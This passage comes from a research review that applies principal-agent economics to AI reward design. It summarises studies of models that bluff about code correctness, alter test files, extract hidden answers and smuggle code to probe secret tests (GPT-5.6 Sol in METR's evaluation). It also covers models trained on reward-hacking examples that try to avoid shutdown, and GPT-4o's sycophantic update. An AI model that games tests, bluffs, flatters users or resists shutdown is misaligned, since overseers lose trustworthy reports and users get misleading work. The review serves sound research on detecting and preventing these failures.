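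Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to isolating a cause, because they control how strongly the reward favours the fault. They ask a model whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" earns b, and the reward never checks it. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function really fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while the honest answer pays only with probability p, the model's rate of finding a valid input. As a first approximation, training should favour honesty if

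pr / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, initially found a valid input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. If b and r are both 1, an honest answer earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1. With b still at 1, r has to exceed 1.36 for honesty to earn more than bluffing. A designer can calculate this predicted ratio before training, as with Wang and Huang's distortion index, but Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the prediction.

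The experiments had seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty counted as "collapsed" if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20 per cent of the cases that called for it. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Six of the seven conditions also had a lower ratio at which every run with a working checker collapsed.

The models bluffed even though they still had the relevant knowledge. In the logic puzzles, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to identify the right answer from the model's internal activity, and it could still do so after honesty had collapsed. Displaced effort is an unlikely explanation for the bluffing because the reward didn't penalize longer answers, which leaves the reward itself as the remaining explanation.

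The outcome depends on more than the initial rewards, because the model's skill changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same initial average. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs under the normal reward at first became less honest but then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. The models had got better at supporting their honest answers, so those answers began to receive higher rewards than bluffs. All four lottery runs collapsed, because better answers received no extra reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the agent's skill is fixed.

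Increasing the reward for the honest answer also helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 2, two code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, one model recognised only 45 per cent of correct functions and the other 52 per cent. Training that makes a model more likely to answer "buggy" for buggy functions also makes it somewhat more likely to give that answer for correct ones, and a large enough reward makes this side effect serious.

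### Length, rewriting and style

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of code that language models write. Only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so the number of studies overstates how much researchers know about side effects.

Kadam describes two mechanisms that may make answers too long. Singhal and colleagues studied RLHF and traced much of the improvement in reward to longer answers, which reward models tend to favour. Liu and colleagues found a bias in the GRPO algorithm that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The original version of GRPO divides an answer's penalty by its length, so each word of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each word of a short one. The training method can thus worsen a quality that the reward omits, even when the reward is neutral. Neither study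 measured whether the resulting code was harder to maintain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, measured how much of a program a model changes when it fixes a bug. Programmers usually want small changes that they can check quickly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty programs with a reward for passing the tests, and told it not to rewrite everything. Accuracy rose, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch. Another version, trained with an additional reward for resembling human fixes, reached similar accuracy with changes about as small as a human programmer's. Since there was little trade-off between passing the tests and keeping changes small, the first model's rewriting does not seem to be displaced effort, in which a model gives up small changes to pass more tests.

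The same study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write stories that an automatic judge would prefer to human ones. The trained model won more comparisons, but its stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories, and about 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Because the judge compared whole stories, the reward in principle covered every quality of a single story, but not variety across stories. An ominous tone may raise each story's score even though readers would tire of a hundred such stories.

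### Qualities that did not decline

The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also left out accuracy on tasks other than HotpotQA. That accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on HotpotQA rose. Science scores in the Indian schools did not fall either, and in fact rose, when teachers earned bonuses for mathematics and language. Training a model on one subject need not make it worse at another, because it can spend as much computation on a science question after training as before.

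Two qualities can also improve together. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three small models on 200 programming problems, with and without a code-quality score in the reward. An automatic analyser calculated the score by detecting faults such as unused code, excessive complexity and security weaknesses.

| Model | Quality without and with the quality reward | Correctness without and with the quality reward |
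|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766, 0.878 | 0.567, 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859, 0.894 | 0.601, 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791, 0.864 | 0.305, 0.217 |

Adding quality to the reward reduced the share that depended on correctness, so a model with a fixed amount of effort should have become less correct. Instead, Qwen became clearly more correct and Llama stayed about the same. Perhaps cleaner programs contain fewer mistakes, or the quality score helped the model learn when its programs all passed or all failed the tests.

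OLMo, the smallest model, lost correctness. The reward weighted quality at 0.5 and correctness at 0.3, so OLMo's gain in quality raised its reward by about 0.037 and its loss of correctness lowered it by about 0.026. The trade increased its reward overall, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that correctness did not suffer holds for only two of their three models.

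### Training on examples of reward hacking

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues published in 2025, contains more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on short, harmless tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Taylor and colleagues trained several models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate the examples. The models also exploited rewards in new settings. When they could choose who graded them, they tended to choose less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high score. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid shutdown.

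The experiment examines what else may change once a model has learned to hack. It cannot show that an incomplete reward produces hacking, because the models learned by imitation and not from a reward. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite the experiment as a reason to catch hacking before it develops into broader misalignment. Nothing similar appears in the economic experiments. A piece rate may have led Fujian workers to fit parts carelessly, but nobody reported that it made them dishonest outside work.

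### Adding the missing quality to the reward

The most direct remedy is to measure the omitted quality and reward it, as a school authority does when it adds open-ended questions to a test. Damani and colleagues did this for calibration. If q is the model's stated confidence, their reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer

0 − q² for a wrong one

Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.2 if it states a confidence of 100 per cent and 0.36 if it states 60 per cent. The model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual chance of being right. Training with this reward produced the much lower calibration errors in the last row of the earlier table, but reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues had the model imitate sample discussions of uncertainty before training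 it on mathematics. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suggest that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew, which would be a case of lost skill.

Shi and colleagues largely restored the model's refusals by making unanswerable problems 10 per cent of the training data, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The model may have forgotten how to refuse, or it may only have learned that refusing earned no reward. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the new problems gave the model both practice at refusing and a reward for it.

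A model can game a measure of code quality when that measure is its only reward. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe early experiments in which a model rewarded only for the absence of detected defects learned to write empty programs or ones that contained only comments. They then combined the defect check with tests of whether the program worked. On database tasks, the combined reward beat the other methods they tried on both function and security, for models of three sizes. On a broader set of security tasks, their smallest model did slightly worse than one trained to imitate safe solutions.

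Training on a combined reward may still raise the quality score more than quality itself. Robeyns and Aitchison checked for this by showing people pairs of programs from two versions of Qwen without saying which version wrote which. People preferred the program from the version trained with the quality score in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons. Kadam got less encouraging results when he compared several techniques with a simple alternative, in which an untrained model writes several programs and an analyser helps to pick the best. The techniques that trained the model clearly beat this alternative only on the issues that their own analysers counted. The two results are compatible, because Robeyns and Aitchison compared their model with one trained without the quality score, not with a program chosen from several.

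### Grading the whole answer

An employer who distrusts narrow measures can ask a supervisor for an overall judgement. Similarly, AI developers can have a language model grade the whole answer, sometimes against a *rubric*, a list of detailed criteria. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that using varied reward signals can reduce the problems of optimising a single score, and describes rubrics as a popular way to get this variety. The position paper doesn't test this claim by training a model.

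*TruthRL* (2025) compares two graders for training a model with a reward meant to encourage truthful answers and admissions of uncertainty. With a rule-based grader, the model gave false answers only 3.6 per cent of the time, but its truthfulness score was −3.6 because it gave hardly any meaningful answers. With a language model as the grader, it gave false answers 19.4 per cent of the time and scored 37.2. A rule that looks for exact wording probably marks many good answers as wrong, which makes it safer for the model not to answer.

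A broad grader still has biases, as the ominous stories show, and so does a supervisor. A supervisor may also refuse to pay a promised bonus. This problem does not arise in AI training because the program assigns the reward automatically.

### Staying close to the starting model

Since the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell as the model moved away from its starting point, a designer could limit how far it moves. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

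reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's word choices differ from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. The penalty works somewhat like a weaker incentive for a human worker, except that the model relies on the starting model's habits, whereas the worker relies on his own willingness to do the neglected task.

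Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, prevents reward hacking. They used arithmetic puzzles that the model could pass by altering the test file instead of solving the puzzle. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the model hacked in more than 96 per cent of cases at every setting. They explain that KL compares the models word by word, whereas hacking is a property of the whole answer. An altered test file can consist almost entirely of ordinary code, so it may incur little penalty.

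The penalties in this test were also mild. Models solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles before this training, so learning a hack that nearly always passed raised the reward by about 0.8. At β = 0.01, KL would have to reach 80 to cancel that gain. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have limited what the model could learn. In the story experiment, stronger penalties kept the stories closer to human ones but reduced the gain in reward.

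### Comparing answers with good examples

Because some qualities are easier to show than to define, Damani and colleagues also trained a second model in the same experiments, called a discriminator, to tell the first model's answers from a set of examples. The first model's reward was its test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the answer was one of the examples. The discriminator kept learning throughout, so it could easily recognise tricks that became common.

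On the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced hacking to 1 per cent and raised the share of puzzles solved from 20 to 60 per cent, even though a tenth of the examples contained hacks. Hacking rose briefly early in training, then fell back to almost nothing. For stories, the share that a judge preferred to a human story rose from 2 to 22 per cent. This was a slightly smaller rise than without the discriminator, but the stories remained varied.

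Multiplying the two parts of the reward, instead of adding them, can make an honest attempt earn more than a hack. Suppose the discriminator gives 0 to an obvious hack and 0.5 to an honest answer, and the model solves 20 per cent of puzzles honestly. If the designer adds the two parts, a hack earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. If she multiplies them, a hack earns 0 and an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average. Hoppe and Kusterer's merchant used the same principle when she paid only if both products sold.

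An employer can also judge work against good examples, but she can't retrain her inspector after every few hundred pieces. The method needs many examples, and researchers must choose carefully what to compare. When the discriminator saw complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. Damani and colleagues reduced this kind of instability but did not eliminate it.

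### Building skill before cutting the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest improving a model's skill before training it with rewards that could encourage bluffing. They first rewarded a model only for verdicts that it could support with a valid proof, which raised its success rate from 66 to 77 per cent. They then switched to rewards that had made the original model bluff. Because the model was now more skilled, the ratio of the honest answer's reward to the bluff's rose from 0.92 to about 1.07 under the same reward scheme. Honesty stayed at 67 per cent or above in three runs. In runs that used that scheme from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered to at most 47 per cent. The extra stage requires more computation and an answer that the designer can check.

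### Changing the model's internal activity

Meek and colleagues changed the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. Without this change, the model hacked 27 per cent of these tasks and solved 75 per cent of the original versions.

Researchers collected transcripts in which the model hacked or declined to hack, and calculated the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two. They capped the activity along that direction, subtracting any excess and changing nothing below the cap. If the cap were 2 and the activity reached 5, they would subtract 3. With capping, the model hacked at most 3 per cent of tasks and its ability did not change significantly. The most effective version added a fixed adjustment, found by optimisation, at every step of the model's reasoning. It eliminated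 hacking in the test, and the share of original tasks solved rose to 82 per cent.

Giving the model written principles against reward hacking, much as an employer gives a worker instructions, worked almost as well and took far fewer resources. Meek and colleagues found that the model hacked only 2 per cent of the tasks when given these principles. They expect the principles to become less effective over long tasks and warn that hostile prompts may undo most of the benefit.

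The adjustments also reduced hacking on 309 written tasks from School of Reward Hacks, after the researchers reset the thresholds using other examples. In a separate test, the model wrote short stories in which a character faced an awkward question. Pushing the model's activity towards hacking made the characters lie more often, and pushing it away from hacking made them somewhat more honest. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests.

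These experiments changed the model after training, so they don't fix the reward that led it to hack. They also covered only one model, and each of the 103 transcripts took about three hours to produce on a powerful processor. Meek and colleagues advise against rewarding a model during training for keeping its activity below the cap, because earlier research found that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity from such detectors.

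## Tests and records of language-model agents at work

Most people who use a language model cannot change the rewards that trained it. They can only give it a task, tell it how they will judge the result, and look at what it produces. If the model neglects something they wanted, the cause may be the rewards used in training or the grading described in the prompt. The model may also be unable to do that part of the work, or the instructions may not have made clear that it mattered.

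### Promising a model a reward for good work

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave about 1,300 tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, each model rated its motivation for a task from 0 to 100, chose between two tasks, and carried tasks out. A language model then graded the answers on seven qualities, including effort. The experiment had no principal, so it did not test what models do when someone cannot see their work.

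When a model consistently preferred one task to another, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated with judged effort (0.31 to 0.44) and with overall performance (0.33 to 0.41). A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in performance. These correlations don't show that low motivation causes poor work, because models gave low ratings to some tasks that they said they couldn't do.

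Nahum and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by adding a sentence to the same tasks. One version promised $1,000 for success. Another told the model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. The discouraging sentences reduced judged effort, performance and answer length, while the encouraging ones had mixed effects. However, telling a model not to try hard is close to instructing it to do less, so the model may have been following an instruction rather than responding to incentives.

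*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a framework for agents that work for the same person over months. The agent gains or loses computing power and permissions according to its checked results. Su first tested the framework in a simulation where the person cannot see the agent's effort and the agent may falsely claim success. Compared with a fixed prompt, the full framework raised the success rate from 54.4 to 81.1 per cent and cut the rate of false claims from 33.3 to 11.5 per cent. But Su wrote the agent's response to incentives into the simulation, so these figures follow from the paper's assumptions and are not evidence of how language models behave.

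Su also ran 240 trials with two real models on 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several people's calendars. A program checked every answer, so the principal could observe every result. In half the trials, the prompt added that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. The smaller model succeeded in 90 per cent of tasks without this message and 86.7 per cent with it, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.62). This was a weak test, because the model almost always succeeded at three of the four types of task. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement, and the model solved nine without the message and eight with it.

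In other trials, the more valuable tasks went to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget, and any failed task could be retried once. Success rose to 100 per cent, but the cost was almost five times that of trials with the ordinary prompt. Because the model, the budget and the number of attempts all changed together, the improvement is not evidence that a model tried harder.

Neither study tests effort substitution, because the promised reward covered the whole task and gave the model no reason to move effort from one part to another. The promise had a clearer effect when Nahum and colleagues offered the $1,000 for one task in a pair. Models then became substantially more likely to choose that task.

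### Choosing between a paid task and helping another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this kind of choice with real models and exact payoffs. In his game, two agents each choose among several options of their own, one of which is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but its partner can. Each agent therefore either answers a simple question for its own reward or gives up some reward to look up which of its partner's options is unsafe, and can then post a warning. In the main version, warnings are anonymous and the reward for team success does not depend on who helped.

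The clearest test replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if the model looked up the danger and failed otherwise. The model earned 0.35 for answering the question. For looking up the danger, it earned a share of the team's success, worth 1 in total, minus a deduction for the lookup. If the deduction is 0.10, the model earns more by looking up the danger only if its share is above 0.45. With a share of 0.40, it earns 0.30 for the lookup and 0.35 for answering the question, although the lookup would be far better for the team.

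Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions for each of five models. Three of them switched close to the point where helping began to pay:

| | Helped when it cost 0.05 | Helped when it made no difference | Helped when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The stated reward changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped helping when its share fell slightly, and inability cannot explain this because the lookup was the same simple action throughout. All five models also understood the payoffs, identifying the action with the higher payoff at least 99.7 per cent of the time in a separate check.

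This is consistent with Su's result, because Su promised a bonus in his message for success at a task the model was already doing, whereas Malenfant's payoffs favoured one action over another.

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every combination of share and cost. When helping reduced its own payoff, Fable 5 still helped in 97.9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of such cases, but in only 14.8 per cent when the loss was 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, whereas an agent that maximised its payoff with occasional mistakes would have helped less often. In their written reasoning, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

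Willingness to help in one setting did not carry over to another. When two agents played the full game without a script, Fable looked up the danger in 55.6 per cent of cases when the lookup was free and never when it cost 0.40. Its team did not succeed at any of the lookup costs.

Malenfant also used an automatic procedure to rewrite the models' prompts to raise their scores in the game. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its lookup rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The game was designed so that the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed which option was unsafe, success fell to 12.5 per cent under one new pattern and zero under another. A principal who saw only the original success rate would have thought that the agents had become excellent at warning each other. Malenfant then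 designed a procedure that rewards a lookup for its contribution to the result. With the prompts it produced, the models kept looking up the danger under all three patterns.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have published a direct replication of a two-task experiment like Fehr and Schmidt's with a language model as the agent. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a related problem, in which the agent secretly chooses a language model and how many tokens (units of text) to use. They base costs and quality on real models' results in mathematics and general knowledge. But the principal and agent in their test are simple learning algorithms, so the test doesn't show how a language model would respond to the contract.

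A replication could also test whether the form of a reward affects a model as it does people. In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005) found, as Fehr and Schmidt had, that voluntary bonuses worked better than explicit incentives, but generous wages paid in advance did worse than either. There is little reason to assume that models share this pattern. *Teaming Up with AI* notes that AI agents' response to incentives is less clear than people's and depends on how the agents were trained.

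For a coding agent, a suitable experiment would use the same model, the same programming tasks and the same computation budget, with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Asks for readable code | Stated grading |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Automatic tests only |
| B | Yes | Automatic tests only |
| C | Yes | Automatic tests and a review of readability |

Researchers would then measure correctness and readability the same way for all three. If the code is more readable under B than under A, the original instructions were unclear. If it is more readable under C than under B, the stated grading matters, because nothing else differs. If correctness is also lower under C than under B, that would suggest the agent had moved effort from correctness to readability.

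An agent that writes equally unreadable code under all three prompts may still be able to write readable code. Training on test results may have given it a habit that no description of the grading can change. To test its ability, researchers could give the same agent a finished program and ask it only to make the code readable. If it does this well, it has the skill and didn't use it in the original task. To find out whether the training reward caused the habit, researchers would have to train two copies of the model on different rewards, as in the experiments that added a quality score to the reward.

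An agent may also divide its effort badly, even if it can do every part of the work. *Teaming Up with AI* describes experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) in which one AI agent divided a budget among others working on a project. Agents could predict which tasks needed more resources, but could not always turn those predictions into the best division. When a conventional algorithm used the agent's estimates to divide the budget, the project lost less quality, especially when the budget was tight. An agent could therefore neglect part of a job because it plans badly, even when every part is rewarded.

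Malenfant's experiment comes closest to this comparison, since he changed only the stated payoffs. But his models chose between two actions instead of dividing a budget, and the work they neglected was helping another agent, not some quality of their own output. Adding written principles, as Meek and colleagues did, resembles the change from A to B. The principles nearly eliminated hacking without any change in the reward, so a model's bad behavior under a bad measure can depend heavily on its instructions.

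### Code that passes its tests but is not fit to use

In ordinary software projects, experienced reviewers can judge qualities that automatic tests miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares reviewers' judgements with test results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38 per cent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

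METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks. None could be merged into the project without substantial further work. The four attempts that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
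| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

If the agent had achieved correctness by neglecting everything else, attempts that passed the tests should have had more faults of other kinds. METR found no large difference, but four attempts are too few to be conclusive. A more able agent might also do better at both correctness and the rest of the work.

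METR didn't show the agent the tests and told it to implement each request fully, so the prompt gave it no reason to aim only at passing the tests. Its training may still have favoured results that a program can check, which METR suggests as one reason to expect such a gap. Unclear instructions seem a less likely cause for the basic requests, which METR judged to be clear and to require no private knowledge. But METR thought that prompts written for each project, with good examples, might help to close the gap, so it didn't treat the result as the limit of what agents could do.

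#### A larger review by the projects' own maintainers

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. According to METR's counts for the individual models, 265 of the solutions had passed the tests. To check whether the tests were rejecting good work, METR also included 31 solutions that had failed, and found that the tests had done so on one of 27 problems.

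The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and a maintainer would approve 20 of those solutions. The adjusted figure is 29, about half of the 60 that passed the tests.

METR found that about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not fit to merge, even after it adjusted the approval rate. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate. METR also found weak evidence that approval was improving more slowly than test results, but this depended on which models it included.

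The maintainers rejected solutions for poor code quality, breaking other parts of the project and failing to solve the original problem. Only code quality is clearly something the agents neglected. A solution that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem shows that the tests measured even the main task badly.

Models that passed tests about equally often could still differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. General programming ability therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 may have lacked a particular skill, or its training may have rewarded quality less, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

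Unclear instructions are a more serious possibility here. In a discussion of faulty coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that open-source programmers often settle what they want through long exchanges, so the written problem, the accepted code and the tests may not match. An agent that sees only the written problem can break a convention it was never told about. Epoch AI's page on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

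The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR says it is not claiming that agents cannot pass review, and it expects that better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems. Its results are good evidence that passing tests overstates how much usable work an agent has done, but much weaker evidence that rewards for passing tests caused the faults. The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

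### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

METR's code reviews looked for neglected qualities in honest work. In June 2026, METR (2026) encountered the other problem, reward hacking, when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same basic agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests that METR had kept secret. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

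| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR warns that none of these figures robustly measures the model's capabilities. METR's tasks cannot give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

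The estimates vary because it is hard to tell inability from misdirected effort. When the model copies a hidden answer, METR doesn't learn whether it could have found the answer honestly. METR can score the attempt as a failure, which assumes the model couldn't do the task, or as a success, which assumes that copying shows skill. An employer has the same problem with a teacher who gives pupils the answers, because their scores no longer show how well she can teach.

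Inability alone does not explain the cheating, because a model that can't solve a problem could submit a poor answer instead. The instructions may have contributed. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that a task forbids, but METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Running the same tasks with different wording would measure this effect, but METR did not report such a comparison. It also did not identify which training rewards, if any, encouraged the behaviour.

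METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it warned that a later model with less recorded misconduct might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication under its agreement with METR, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### An update that rewarded approval at the expense of candour

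The clearest case from a widely used product concerns user approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update led to more flattering answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

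Adding another measure to a reward can increase distortion. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores 0.90 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 40 per cent, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so the combined reward favours flattery even though the main signal still favours candour.

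OpenAI's checks before release had the same gap, because no evaluation specifically measured flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The harm also took time to appear. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give encouragement a thumbs-up and regret the resulting decision a month later, but no rating records that regret.

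The updated GPT-4o was probably capable of more balanced answers, since the previous version had given them. Before fully withdrawing the update, OpenAI also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and says this reduced much of the harm, so the updated model could evidently behave better under different instructions. The reward is a more plausible cause here than in the coding studies, because OpenAI knew what it had changed in training and could compare the versions before and after.

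It was still not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed together. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to compare the candour of two versions that were identical except that only one was trained with the new signal. OpenAI reports that it tested individual changes before combining them and that each had looked beneficial, but none of its release evaluations measured flattery. It has since said that it will add such evaluations and will block a release over poor behaviour even when user ratings are good.
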